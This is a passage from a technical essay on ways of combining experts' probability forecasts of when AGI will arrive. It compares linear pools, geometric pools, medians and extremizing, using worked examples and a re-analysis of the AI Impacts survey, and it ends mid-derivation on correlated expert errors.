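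Replacing the 500-year forecaster with a 5,000-year one moves the geometric pool's 50% date by 19 years, from year 44 to year 63, compared with 6 years for the linear pool. But the geometric pool's 80% date moves only from year 80 to year 104, whereas the linear pool's moves from year 375 to nearly year 3,700.

### Pooling densities

The geometric pool above works on the cumulative probabilities, one date at a time. One can also apply the geometric mean to the experts' probability densities, meaning the probability per year that each expert places around each date:

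f(t) = c × [f₁(t) × f₂(t) × … × fₙ(t)]^(1/n),

where the constant c makes the total probability equal one. This is the version that statisticians usually mean by a logarithmic pool of distributions.

Each of the three forecasters has a constant hazard, so each density is λe^(−λt), where λ is 0.693 divided by the median wait. Multiplying the densities adds the exponents, and taking the cube root divides the sum by three. The pooled density therefore has a constant hazard equal to the average of 0.0693, 0.0139 and 0.0014, which is 0.0282. Its median wait is 0.693/0.0282, or about 25 years.

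The shortest forecast, at 10 years, dominates this average because it supplies 82% of the total. Changing it to 5 years would lower the pooled median to about 13.5 years, while changing the 500-year forecast to 5 million years would raise the median by less than half a year. The arithmetic mean of dates has the opposite weakness, because the longest forecast dominates it.

So geometric pooling of the same three people's forecasts puts AGI either 44 or 25 years away, depending on what is averaged. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, explain why the results can differ. Geometric means of probabilities generally don't add up to 100%, so they have to be rescaled. The rescaling depends on the *partition*, the way the possibilities are divided into mutually exclusive cases, so the geometric pool is defined only relative to a partition. The date-by-date version uses two cases for each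 date, "by then" and "later", while the density version treats every possible arrival date as its own case.

The geometric mean of the forecasters' three probabilities for the first ten years is 9.6%. Adding up the geometric means for each moment in those years also gives 9.6%, because the forecasters spread their probability within the decade in fairly similar ways. After year 10, they spread it differently. The 10-year forecaster puts almost all of it in the next few decades, while the 500-year forecaster spreads it over centuries. The geometric mean of their probabilities for the whole later period is 75%, but adding up the geometric means for each moment gives only 29%, because a geometric mean is small wherever one of the probabilities is small. Rescaling the two periods to total 100% gives the first ten years 9.6/(9.6 + 75), or 11%, with the first method and 9.6/(9.6 + 29), or 25%,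 with the second.

The density version does not depend on whether the wait is measured in years or log years, as Alex Mennen showed in the discussion under the blog post *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*. A change of scale multiplies every expert's density at a given date by the same factor, so it multiplies their geometric mean by that factor too. The date-by-date version does not depend on the scale either, so this doesn't help to choose between them.

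### Updating before or after pooling

The best-known theoretical argument for the geometric pool concerns new evidence. Suppose all the experts learn the same fact and agree on how likely it would be under each possibility. We can update each expert's forecast and then pool the results, or pool the forecasts first and then update the pooled one. A pool is *externally Bayesian* if both orders always give the same answer.

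Suppose the two experts who say 10% and 1% both hear of a breakthrough they consider ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by the date in question as if it won't. Their odds rise tenfold, to 10/9 and 10/99, so they now say 53% and 9%. The linear pool of these is 31%, but multiplying the odds of the earlier 5.5% linear pool by ten gives 37%. The geometric pool is 25% whether the update comes before or after pooling.

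Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use a short piece of algebra to show why geometric pooling gives the same result whether one updates before or after pooling. Updating multiplies each expert's probability for a case by the same number L, the likelihood of the evidence in that case, and then rescales. If the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one, the geometric mean of the updated probabilities contains the factor L^(w₁ + … + wₙ), which equals L. Apart from rescaling, it is therefore the old geometric mean times L, which is also the result of updating the pool. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that for densities, under certain regularity conditions, no other pooling formula has this property. Dietrich and List consider the conditions technical and not compelling in themselves. Without them, somewhat more general formulas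 also have the property.

Dietrich and List argue that the order matters because someone could manipulate it. In the example, a person choosing whether to publish the breakthrough before or after the experts met could move the linear pool by six percentage points. Dietrich and List limit this argument to experts who share all their information but interpret it differently. When each expert has private evidence, their updates reflect several separate discoveries, and there is no reason to count them as one when pooling.

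Genest's theorem is about the density version, but the date-by-date version uses a different partition for each date, so evidence about dates can make the result depend on whether the forecasts are updated before or after pooling. Suppose ten years pass without AGI. With constant hazard rates, each forecaster's outlook is the same as at the start, so pooling afresh gives a median of 44 more years. Updating the original pooled curve instead gives a median of 39 more years. The density version gives about 25 in either order.

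Mennen objects to that consistency, arguing that new evidence should also change how much one trusts each expert. If AGI has not arrived after a century, the 10-year forecaster was badly wrong, having given that outcome a chance of about one in 1,000. If the weights in the linear pool are treated as the probabilities that each expert is right, nearly all the weight shifts to the other forecasters, and the pool's yearly chance of AGI falls to 0.4%. The density version still gives 2.8% a year, mostly because of the 10-year forecaster.

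One can lower that forecaster's weight by hand, but then updating before pooling no longer gives the same result as pooling before updating. Dietrich and List note that an externally Bayesian pool may use different weights for different sets of opinions, but must use the same weights for two sets if updating on shared evidence would turn one into the other. A defender can answer that for a single forecast made today, no evidence about anyone's reliability arrives between pooling the forecasts and using the result. That is fair, but external Bayesianity is then of little use, since it only matters when people keep updating.

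### Whether extreme forecasts carry more evidence

A second argument does not depend on what happens later. *Log odds* measure the strength of evidence, in the sense that Bayes' rule simply adds to them. If all experts start from the same prior and expert i then sees evidence Eᵢ about an event X,

log odds of expert i = log odds of the prior + ln[P(Eᵢ | X)/P(Eᵢ | not X)].

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the geometric pool, which averages experts' log odds, as the view of an imaginary expert who started from the shared prior and received evidence of average strength. Suppose the prior is 10%. An expert who still says 10% has learned nothing, while one who says 0.1% has seen evidence that favors "no" by 111 to 1. Pooling their forecasts gives 1.0%, the same as updating the prior on evidence that favors "no" by about 10.5 to 1, the square root of 111.

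If only the second expert is informed, the best answer is 0.1%. Both pools are too high, but 1.0% is much closer than 5%. Supporters such as Jaime Sevilla see this as an advantage of averaging log odds, since the pool responds when an informed expert's evidence gets stronger.

Pettigrew and Weisberg give a cleaner example. Two people start with the same uniform prior about how often a coin lands heads. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 flips, which suggests a fair coin. The linear pool of their densities has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, and little in the middle. The geometric pool has a single peak at 50% and is the same density a person would have after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. It is centered correctly but reflects only half of the flips they saw.

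The argument assumes that extreme forecasts come from strong evidence, but Mennen denies that this is generally true. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts predicting the exact sequence of 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The other gives a particular sequence a 10% chance. Anyone without special knowledge would give the one-in-a-million forecast, so the 10% forecast is the remarkable claim, even though it looks moderate.

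Mennen wrote that averaging log odds is never correct. One commenter offered a counterexample in which each forecaster's log odds equal the correct log odds plus random noise. With enough forecasters, the average of the log odds then converges on the truth, while the average of the probabilities does not. Mennen answered that with only one such forecaster, averaging log odds would mean taking a noisy estimate at face value, which is already a mistake. The commenter stopped claiming that the method was correct but still held that it converges on the truth in large groups.

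Another commenter built a model that posed a stronger challenge to Mennen's position. In it, a probability starts at 50% and moves at random as news arrives, staying well calibrated throughout. The event then happens with the final probability. Several experts each look at the process once, at a random time, and report the current probability without knowing how late they looked. Whoever looked last knows everything the others know, so the ideal pooled forecast would match theirs, but nobody can tell who that is. On average, though, the more extreme forecasts came later, so averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities in simulations across a wide range of settings. The gap grew as the process became more volatile. Mennen first objected that the experts in the model were overconfident, but withdrew the objection after realizing that they were not.

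The model's starting point of 50% matters a great deal. Mennen later suggested that if well-calibrated people would say about 50% before learning anything, it takes expertise to move far from there. But a newcomer asked about AGI within ten years is unlikely to start at 50%. If the natural starting point is a few percent, the 500-year forecaster's 1.4% could come from someone who has barely looked into the question, while the 10-year forecaster would need evidence to reach 50%. AI timelines may therefore resemble the sequence of coin flips more than the simulation for near dates.

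### The influence of one bad source

A linear pool limits the damage that any single expert can do. With two experts, a worthless forecast can move the average by at most 50 percentage points. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, so a worthless forecast can move the geometric pool arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. In Mennen's example, one expert gives 10% and the other gives 0.0000000001%. The linear pool is 5%, and the geometric pool is about one in 3 million.

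The influence of a single extreme forecast shrinks quickly as the group grows. In a group of 390, about the number who answered one format of the survey's question on full automation, a person who switched from 1% to 0.0000000001% would lower the pooled odds by only 6%. The objection is serious for two or three experts but has little force for a large survey, unless someone answers exactly zero.

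The linear pool also has trouble with bad sources. In a counterexample from the comments, nine people estimate the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in 10. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric pool is about one in 20 million. But another commenter described a case with the same numbers where the tenth person is right. The ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence, and only the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both cases right.

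### Probabilities that don't add up

Mennen mainly objects that the geometric pool violates the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add up. The example in which medians failed shows this too. Exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The pooled odds for A are the cube root of 1 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.48, which is a probability of 32.5%. B and C get the same probability, so the total is about 97% instead of 100%.

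Sevilla replied in *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* that the problem comes from merging B and C into "not A" before pooling. Pooling the odds over all three outcomes at once gives each exactly one third. In Sevilla's view, merging is risky because the strength of evidence for A against "not A" depends on how the probability of "not A" is split between B and C. A commenter gave the example of a coin that is either fair or has the same face on both sides. If it lands heads, that is evidence against "fair" if the alternative is two heads, but conclusive evidence for "fair" if the alternative is two tails.

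Mennen agreed that the cause was the experts' disagreement about what happens if A does not, but did not accept that this justified the pooling method. If one pools all outcomes together and rescales, the pooled probability of A depends on which other outcomes the survey includes. It is 32.5% when the experts consider only A, and one third when they also consider B and C.

For the three forecasters, the difference is much larger than one percentage point, even though each forecaster's probability for the first ten years stays the same. If the partition has two cases, before and after year 10, the combined chance of AGI by year 10 is 11%. If it also separates years 10 to 50 from everything later, the chance rises to 17%, and with ever finer divisions it approaches the density version's 25%.

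The date-by-date version avoids this but has a smaller inconsistency. Its pooled curve never falls, because no expert's odds fall as the date gets later. Subtraction gives the probability of any period, and these probabilities add up, but they differ from the result of pooling the experts' direct answers about the period. If A, B and C are arrival before 2040, between 2040 and 2060, and after 2060, subtraction gives 35% for B, while pooling the experts' answers about B alone gives 32.5%.

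No formula can fix this completely. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no pool can preserve sums, as the linear pool does, and also be externally Bayesian. Copying one expert and ignoring the rest meets both conditions, but it does not combine forecasts. The paper also reports the view of Lindley, and of Genest and Zidek, that neither test is decisive, since a pooled forecast is not one person's belief and need not behave like one. In *Opinion Pooling* (2025), Elkin and Pettigrew take the practical view that no single strategy works for every occasion.

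### The veto of 0% and 100%

An expert who answers exactly 0% gives odds of zero, which makes the product of the odds zero and sets the geometric pool to 0%, whatever the others believe. An expert who answers 100% gives infinite odds and sets the pool to 100%. If the group contains one of each, the formula multiplies zero by infinity, so the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by allowing only experts who give every possibility some chance.

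A forecast of "practically never" therefore affects the geometric pool very differently from a forecast of "never". If the third forecaster's median were 5 million years, the pool would still reach 50% after about 133 years, but if that forecaster said "never", it would stay at 0% for every date.

A survey respondent who types 0% may mean anything from "less than 1%" to "impossible". The linear pool gives almost the same result for all of these, but the geometric pool is sensitive to the exact probability, which the survey didn't record.

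### The AI Impacts survey re-analyzed

Adamczewski encountered this veto when re-analyzing the 2023 survey. Many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. Others had given moderate answers, but the smooth curves fitted to those answers were indistinguishable from 0% or 100% at most dates. As a result, the geometric pool was 0% or 100% for nearly every year.

Computer rounding made the problem worse. Standard number formats can store a probability as small as a billionth of a billionth, but they round one minus that amount to exactly one. High probabilities therefore override the other forecasts sooner than low ones do. In the three-forecaster example, ordinary computer arithmetic would round the 10-year forecaster's probability to exactly 100% after about 540 years, which would make the pooled probability 100% too.

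One remedy is to cap the answers, for instance by replacing everything below 1% with 1% and everything above 99% with 99%. Statisticians call this *winsorizing*. It makes the geometric pool usable, but Adamczewski rejected it for a headline forecast because the choice of cap is highly subjective and changes the results massively. The three forecasters show how much depends on it:

| Cap on each forecaster's probability | 50% date | 80% date |
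|---|---|---|
| None | 44 years | 80 years |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 44 years | 80 years |
| 1% and 99% | 44 years | 113 years |
| 10% and 90% | 50 years | 420 years |

The strictest cap also keeps the pooled probability between 10% and 90%, so it gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving on the first day.

Adamczewski found that when probabilities were capped near 10% and 90%, the survey's geometric pool roughly matched its linear pool, both for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of labor (FAOL). The same is true of the three forecasters. With the cap, their geometric pool gives 20% by year 10, 61% by year 100 and 81% by year 500, all within about two percentage points of the linear pool. On these data, averaging probabilities therefore amounts to ignoring how far below 10% or above 90% anyone went. Adamczewski considers this an extreme degree of distrust, especially since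 the survey asked half the respondents for the dates at which they would give 10% and 90%.

Some distrust may still be justified, because part of the extremity came from the curve-fitting. Earlier analyses of the survey used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable parameters and so cannot generally pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, raising the odds 777-fold. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the data. Replacing them with curves that pass through all three points barely changed the linear and median pools, but a geometric pool would be far more sensitive to such errors because it depends on ratios of odds.

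That left the linear pool and the median. Adamczewski compared them for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In all six cases the median was below the mean at first and above it later, so it concentrated its probability in fewer years. The disagreement about FAOL is partly between two large groups of respondents, one near 0% and the other near 100% at 2080 and 2100, with fewer people in between. The HLMI answers are not so strongly divided.

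The main results are as follows. The third row combines the answers to both questions, with equal weight for each.

| Pooled curve | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Linear pool, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for FAOL at 2116, slightly later than this reconstruction.)

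The linear pool for FAOL takes 59 years to go from 20% to 50%, and another 733 to reach 80%. The median curve goes from 20% to 80% in 55 years. The third row differs in both question and method, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the median.

A narrow pooled curve can also hide how much the respondents disagree. The median curve reaches 20% in 2048, but the middle half of the individual forecasts for that year ranges from 1% to 60%. It reaches 80% in 2103, when the middle half ranges from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski therefore recommends, with very high confidence, showing this range next to the pooled curve.

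## Extremizing: making the pooled forecast more confident

In Pettigrew and Weisberg's coin example, two people had together watched 200 flips, but the geometric pool of their forecasts reflected only 100. *Extremizing* is meant to make up for the missing evidence by moving the pooled probability further from a starting point, usually 50%. A pooled 25% chance of AGI by some date might drop to 10%, and a pooled 75% chance might rise to 90%.

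Extremizing a timeline forecast lowers the chance that AGI arrives by an early date and raises the chance that it arrives by a late one, so the range of likely dates narrows. Whether that improves the forecast depends on what the experts know and on the probabilities they started from.

### The formula

The usual method raises the pooled odds o to a power a, the *extremizing factor*:

o* = o^a.

With a factor of a = 2, odds of 1/3 (25%) become 1/9 (10%), and odds of 3 (75%) become 9 (90%). A factor of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a factor below 1 pulls it back toward 50%, which statisticians call *anti-extremizing*. A pooled forecast of exactly 50% has odds of 1, so it stays the same whatever the factor.

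Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, extremized the geometric pool. Their *logit aggregator* gives the probability

p = o^a / (1 + o^a), where o is the geometric pool's odds.

"Logit" means log odds. The formula averages the experts' log odds, multiplies the average by a, and converts the result back into a probability. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) sets a to 2 and credits Satopää's group with recommending that value. For the three forecasters with median waits of 10, 50 and 500 years, setting a to 2 would cut the geometric pool's chance of AGI by year 10 from 11% to 1.6%, barely above the most skeptical forecaster's 1.4%.

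The blog post *Extremizing with the logistic model* derives the factor by assuming that experts are timid and report, on average, only a fraction λ of the log odds that the available evidence supports. The average of many reports then approaches λ times the correct value, and multiplying it by 1/λ corrects the error. If λ is one half, experts who should say 90% say about 75%, and a factor of 2 restores the 90%. This correction works only if the timidity is proportional. If everyone's log odds were too low by the same fixed amount, we would need to add that amount back instead.

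The same power formula can extremize a linear pool. With a factor of 1.5, the three forecasters' linear pool gives a 12% probability by year 10 instead of 21%, and it reaches 80% in year 184 instead of year 375.

### Noise and missing evidence

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why an average of probabilities tends to be too close to 50%. Noise is part of the reason. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so an error near either end of the scale has more room in one direction than in the other. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of AGI by some near date, and two experts misjudge the odds by a factor of ten in opposite directions. They say 9.2% and 0.1%. The first estimate is too high by about eight percentage points and the second is too low by less than one, so their linear pool is 4.6% instead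 of 1%.

This kind of noise does not shift the median, and Baron and colleagues say it arguably does not shift the average of the log odds either. In the example, the geometric pool is exactly 1%.

The other reason pooled forecasts can be underconfident is that each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. A sensible forecaster in that position stays fairly close to the starting point. The combined evidence can then justify more confidence than any one forecaster has, as in Satopää and Ungar's example of forecasters who each reach 90%. This problem affects the linear pool, the median and the geometric pool. Baron and colleagues find that one transformation, with different settings for the mean and the median, can roughly correct for both noise and missing evidence. They also find that comparing the mean and the median can in principle help to separate the two problems.

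Almost the only reason to extremize a geometric pool is that each expert lacks some of the others' evidence. If the experts all have the same evidence, averaging their log odds already deals with the noise in their forecasts.

### Two experts who both say 25%

Suppose that two experts start from the same prior, see different evidence, and both arrive at a 25% chance of AGI by some date. Suppose also that their evidence is independent, in the sense that once we know whether AGI arrives by then, one expert's evidence tells us nothing about the other's. Someone with both sets of evidence would start from the prior odds o₀ and multiply them by the strength of each set:

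o* = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) = o₁ × o₂ / o₀.

Both experts give odds of 1/3, so the combined odds are 1/9 divided by the prior odds. The right answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Shared prior | What each expert found | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Evidence against | 10% |
| 25% | Nothing that changed the odds | 25% |
| 10% | Evidence in favor | 50% |
| 1% | Strong evidence in favor | 92% |

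The linear pool, the median and the geometric pool all give 25% in every row. Squaring the odds gives 10% in every row, which is right only if the prior was 50%. With a 10% prior, ordinary extremizing lowers the forecast from 25% to 10% when it should raise it to 50%.

A more general formula pushes away from the prior instead of from 50%:

o* = o₀ × (o/o₀)^a.

The logit aggregator is the special case in which the prior odds are 1. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, by Powell, Satopää and colleagues, applies the equivalent formula to an average of probabilities and allows any reference value in place of the prior.

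For n experts with independent evidence, the correct factor is n. If 390 survey respondents each said 55% against a prior of 50%, and their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be about 10^34 to one. Nobody should be that confident, so the evidence of a large group must overlap a great deal.

A comment under the forum post *Aggregating forecasts* describes how to handle the overlap. Each expert's log odds consist of a part that all the experts share and a part from private evidence. The ideal forecast counts the shared part once and adds up the private parts, whereas averaging keeps the shared part but averages the private ones. The commenter suggests using the historical base rate as the shared part, but adds that people often overrate their private evidence, in which case a plain average may be close to right.

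### How overlap determines the factor

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows that the forecasts alone do not determine how much to extremize. For example, someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see it land heads once, and each concludes that the chance of its being the two-headed coin is 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should stay at 2/3, but if they saw different flips of that coin, it should be 4/5.

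Their *partial-information model* turns this into a formula. It treats the relevant evidence as a large collection of tiny pieces, each counting for or against the event. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum. Forecasters disagree only because they use different pieces, either lacking or ignoring the others.

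Suppose that each of n forecasters uses a share δ of all the evidence, that any two of them have a proportion λ of that share in common, and that the group as a whole covers a share δ′. The ideal factor varies from case to case around a central value of

n / (1 + (n − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′)).

(The factor applies to the average of the forecasters' *probits*, a scale that stretches probabilities near 0% and 100% much as log odds do.)

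For two forecasters who each see 30% of the evidence, the central value of the extremizing factor is 2.6 if their evidence doesn't overlap, 1.5 if half of it does, and 1 if they see the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar describe a spectrum from something like averaging, when everyone has the same evidence, to something like voting, when nobody shares any. The factor should rise with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and fall if they collaborate or if the problem is hard.

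The formula also shows why a large survey does not by itself justify a large factor. If even the whole group sees only a small part of the evidence, the square root is close to 1 and the factor is roughly n/(1 + (n − 1)λ). With half of the evidence in common, the factor is 1.5 for three forecasters and just under 2 for 390. With 90% in common, it never exceeds 1.11, however many people answer.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also proved that, unless all the forecasters have the same information, moving the pooled forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm. But their model assumes that the prior is 50% and that every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. They left other priors to later work.

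### When shared evidence reverses the push

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption of a 50% prior and defines extremizing as moving the average further from the prior. In its Phoenix, Arizona example, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. Satopää and Ungar use a similar definition and conclude that moving an average toward the nearer of 0% and 100% is right only if the prior is 50%. Most earlier methods, including the logit aggregator, either assume a 50% prior or leave the prior out.

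In Lichtendahl and colleagues' account, the prior contains what the decision maker and all the experts know, shared evidence is known to all the experts but not to the decision maker, and private evidence is known to only one expert. Each expert's forecast gives the prior some weight. Averaging the forecasts keeps that weight, although the combined private evidence should reduce it, so the average ends up too close to the prior.

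Shared evidence has the opposite effect, as a version of their loan example shows. Two analysts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, which gives a prior of 50%, and each then looks at two past loans. One sees two defaults and says 75%. The other sees one default and one repayment and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

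If the analysts looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted. The correct forecast is then 67%, which is further from the prior than the average is. But if both analysts looked at one of the same loans, that loan must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they saw only three loans, two of which defaulted, so the correct forecast is 60%. The average counted the shared default twice, so the decision maker should anti-extremize.

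Extremizing can still be right when experts share some evidence. If each analyst had seen two defaults and said 75%, the right answer would be 83% with four separate loans and 80% with one in common, both further from the prior than 75%. In another of their models, which uses bell curves, the best forecast is sometimes closer to the prior than the average is, even when the experts share no evidence. In the range of cases they examined, though, the more evidence the experts shared, the less extremizing was warranted and the more situations there were in which anti-extremizing was right.

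### Extremizing a timeline

Extremizing the geometric pool of the three forecasters by a factor of 1.5 around 50% lowers its probability by year 10 from 11% to 4% and raises its probability by year 100 from 89% to 96%. The 50% date stays at year 44. The extremized pool reaches 10% in year 16 and 90% in year 83, a ratio of 5, compared with 12 before extremizing and 22 for each forecaster.

The three people in the example disagree by a factor of 50 and each is very unsure, yet the extremized pool is far more confident about the date than any of them. As the extremizing factor a grows, the curve approaches a vertical step at year 44, so the pooled probability that AGI will arrive in that year approaches 100%, even though none of the three considers that date especially likely.

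A factor below 1 makes the curve wider. With a = 2/3, the pool gives 20% by year 10 and 80% by year 100. The linear pool gives a similar 21% by year 10 but only 63% by year 100.

Extremizing also doesn't change each forecaster's weight in the average it starts from. At year 10, one forecaster gives 50% while the others give 13% and 1.4%. Their average is below 50%, so extremizing around 50% lowers it and moves it further from the first forecaster. Powell and colleagues propose an adjustment for small groups with unusual views. They measure how lopsided the forecasts are, then move the pooled forecast toward the minority if similar minorities have been right in the past, and away from it if they have been wrong. This requires many settled questions with comparable minorities, and no such record exists for the arrival of AGI.

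Powell and colleagues average the probabilities first and then extremize the odds of the average, so a single answer of 0% cannot force the result to 0%. This avoids a problem that Adamczewski met in the AI Impacts survey, where answers of 0% and 100% made the geometric pool useless. Powell and colleagues chose this order because they knew of no principled way to decide how far to adjust answers of 0% and 100%.

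### What the prior for "AGI by 2040" could be

Counting from 2026, 2040 is year 14. The three forecasters then give AGI chances of 62%, 18% and 2%, and their geometric pool is 16%. With a factor of 1.5, the extremized forecast depends on the prior as follows:

| Prior for AGI by 2040 | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 16% | 16% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 1% | 45% |

The same three forecasts and the same factor can therefore halve the pooled probability or nearly triple it.

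A prior of 50% can't be neutral for every date, though it may seem neutral for a single yes-or-no question. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by tomorrow, by 2040 and by the year 3000 believes it will arrive either by tomorrow or after the year 3000. Nobody believes this, but extremizing a whole timeline around 50% treats it as the experts' common starting point.

A low prior seems natural to anyone who starts from how rarely technologies of this importance have appeared. But people dispute which past cases to count, so this approach does not give a single number. Lichtendahl and colleagues also define the prior more broadly, to include everything that the decision maker and the experts both know. For a minister who follows AI news, that includes published test results and the latest models. Only what the experts know beyond this should move the forecast away from the prior.

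The direction of the push depends on the prior, which is the probability that public evidence alone supports. If the prior is a 5% chance of AGI by 2040, the pooled forecast of 16% means that the experts' extra knowledge favors an early arrival, and the forecast should rise. With a prior of 30%, their extra knowledge counts against an early arrival, and the forecast should fall. Rapid public progress in AI raises the prior, so a given expert forecast becomes weaker evidence for AGI by 2040, or even evidence against it.

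A complete timeline needs a prior for every date. One option is a prior with a constant hazard rate, like the individual forecasts. Every row of the table except the first shows the geometric pool with an extremizing factor of 1.5.

| Starting point | 50% date | 80% date | By year 10 | By year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extremizing | 44 | 80 | 11% | 89% |
| 50% at every date | 44 | 67 | 4% | 96% |
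| Prior with a 20-year median | 60 | 101 | 7% | 79% |
| Prior with a 200-year median | 27 | 53 | 20% | 97% |

Extremizing moves the pooled forecast further from the prior, so someone who chooses a long prior out of caution ends up with an earlier forecast than someone who chooses a short one. The pool is earlier than a 200-year prior, so extremizing moves it earlier still. With a 20-year prior, extremizing moves the pool later, because it is already later than the prior.

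Extremizing around a prior with a very short median can make the cumulative probability of AGI fall over time, which is impossible. With a 5-year median, the extremized probability is about 5% by year 40 but 2% by year 100. Extremizing around a fixed 50% avoids this problem.

Satopää and Ungar's method for real-valued forecasts could instead extremize the dates themselves, but the direction of the shift can then depend on whether the waits are averaged in years or in logarithms of years. Suppose the prior wait is 100 years. The arithmetic mean of the three medians is 187 years, which is later than the prior, so extremizing by a factor of 1.5 moves it later still, to 230. The geometric mean is 63 years, which is earlier than the prior, so applying the same factor to the logarithms moves it earlier, to 50.

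### A factor based on the number of experts

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, offer a way to choose the factor without knowing how much evidence the experts share. Their experts forecast a quantity, such as economic growth, and the person combining the forecasts also knows the prior. They looked for the factor with the best guarantee in the worst case, as if an opponent could hand out the evidence in whatever way made the method perform most poorly. For n experts their factor is

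d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

The pooled forecast is the prior plus d times the difference between the average forecast and the prior. The factor d is 1 for a single expert, 1.29 for two, 1.42 for three and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the group grows. In one example, the prior is the economy's historical growth rate of 3% a year, and three models predict growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.3%, and the rule lowers it to about 0.6%.

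The factor levels off because a single rule has to cover very different situations. The ideal factor is n if the experts' evidence is independent and simply adds up, and 1 if they all have the same evidence, so the rule has to use a value in between.

Their guarantee requires the experts' evidence to have diminishing returns, meaning that a new piece of evidence is worth less to someone who already has other pieces. The exact condition, *projective substitutes*, is somewhat stronger and requires that telling two groups of experts the same new fact never makes it harder for one group to predict what the other believes. Without any such condition, no pooling method can guarantee anything useful. Suppose two experts each see a random 0 or 1, and the event happens exactly when their digits differ. Each expert can only forecast 50%, even though the two digits together determine the answer.

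AI forecasters probably meet the condition in some respects. They follow many of the same test results, so a second expert who has studied those results adds less than the first. But some of their knowledge may be more useful in combination. Suppose AGI by 2040 requires both enough computer chips and a new training method, each has an independent 50% chance, and one expert knows whether there will be enough chips while the other knows whether the method will be found. The prior is 25%. An expert who knows their requirement will be met says 50%, but if both requirements will be met, the right answer is 100%. Hearing from one expert removes a third of the expected squared error, and hearing from the other removes the remaining two thirds, so the second expert adds more than the first. Forecasts of AGI involve many requirements of this kind, so the assumption of diminishing returns could easily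 be wrong.

Even where the guarantee holds, it is weak for large groups. Neyman and Roughgarden compare a method's improvement over the prior with the improvement that someone with all the experts' evidence would achieve. For three experts, extremizing raises the guaranteed share of that improvement from 52% to 60%. For 390 experts, it raises the share only from about 0.5% to 0.7%. If those 390 all had the same evidence, plain averaging would achieve the full improvement, but extremizing by 1.73 would achieve only 47% of it. In a large survey whose respondents share most of their evidence, extremizing could therefore lose much of the improvement in exchange for a slightly better worst case.

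The rule's proof also does not cover log odds, so it does not extend to the logit aggregator. One can apply the rule to a linear pool, because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, but the result can fall below 0% or above 100%. With a 50% prior, the three forecasters' extremized linear pool would exceed 100% by year 600. Applying the same factor to log odds avoids this and gives a pooled forecast of 5% by year 10 and 95% by year 100.

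The partial-information model, the Bayesian account and Neyman and Roughgarden's rule all assume that experts with the same evidence would make the same forecast. Under that assumption, experts who expect AGI in 10 years must have very different evidence from those who expect it in 500, which is a strong reason to extremize. But they may have read the same research and started from different priors. In that case, there is no common prior to move the pooled forecast away from, and extremizing would make the forecast more confident without any new evidence.

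## Experts who rely on the same evidence

Averaging forecasts helps because people's mistakes partly cancel. But forecasters who have read the same papers tend to make some of the same mistakes, and averaging more of their forecasts doesn't remove these. The *correlation* between two experts' errors is 0 if one expert's error is no guide to the other's, and 1 if the errors rise and fall exactly together.

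### How many independent experts a group is worth

Suppose that n experts each estimate the same quantity, such as the logarithm of the wait for AGI. Each expert's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has a variance of nσ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n²:

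variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

For k independent experts, it would be σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

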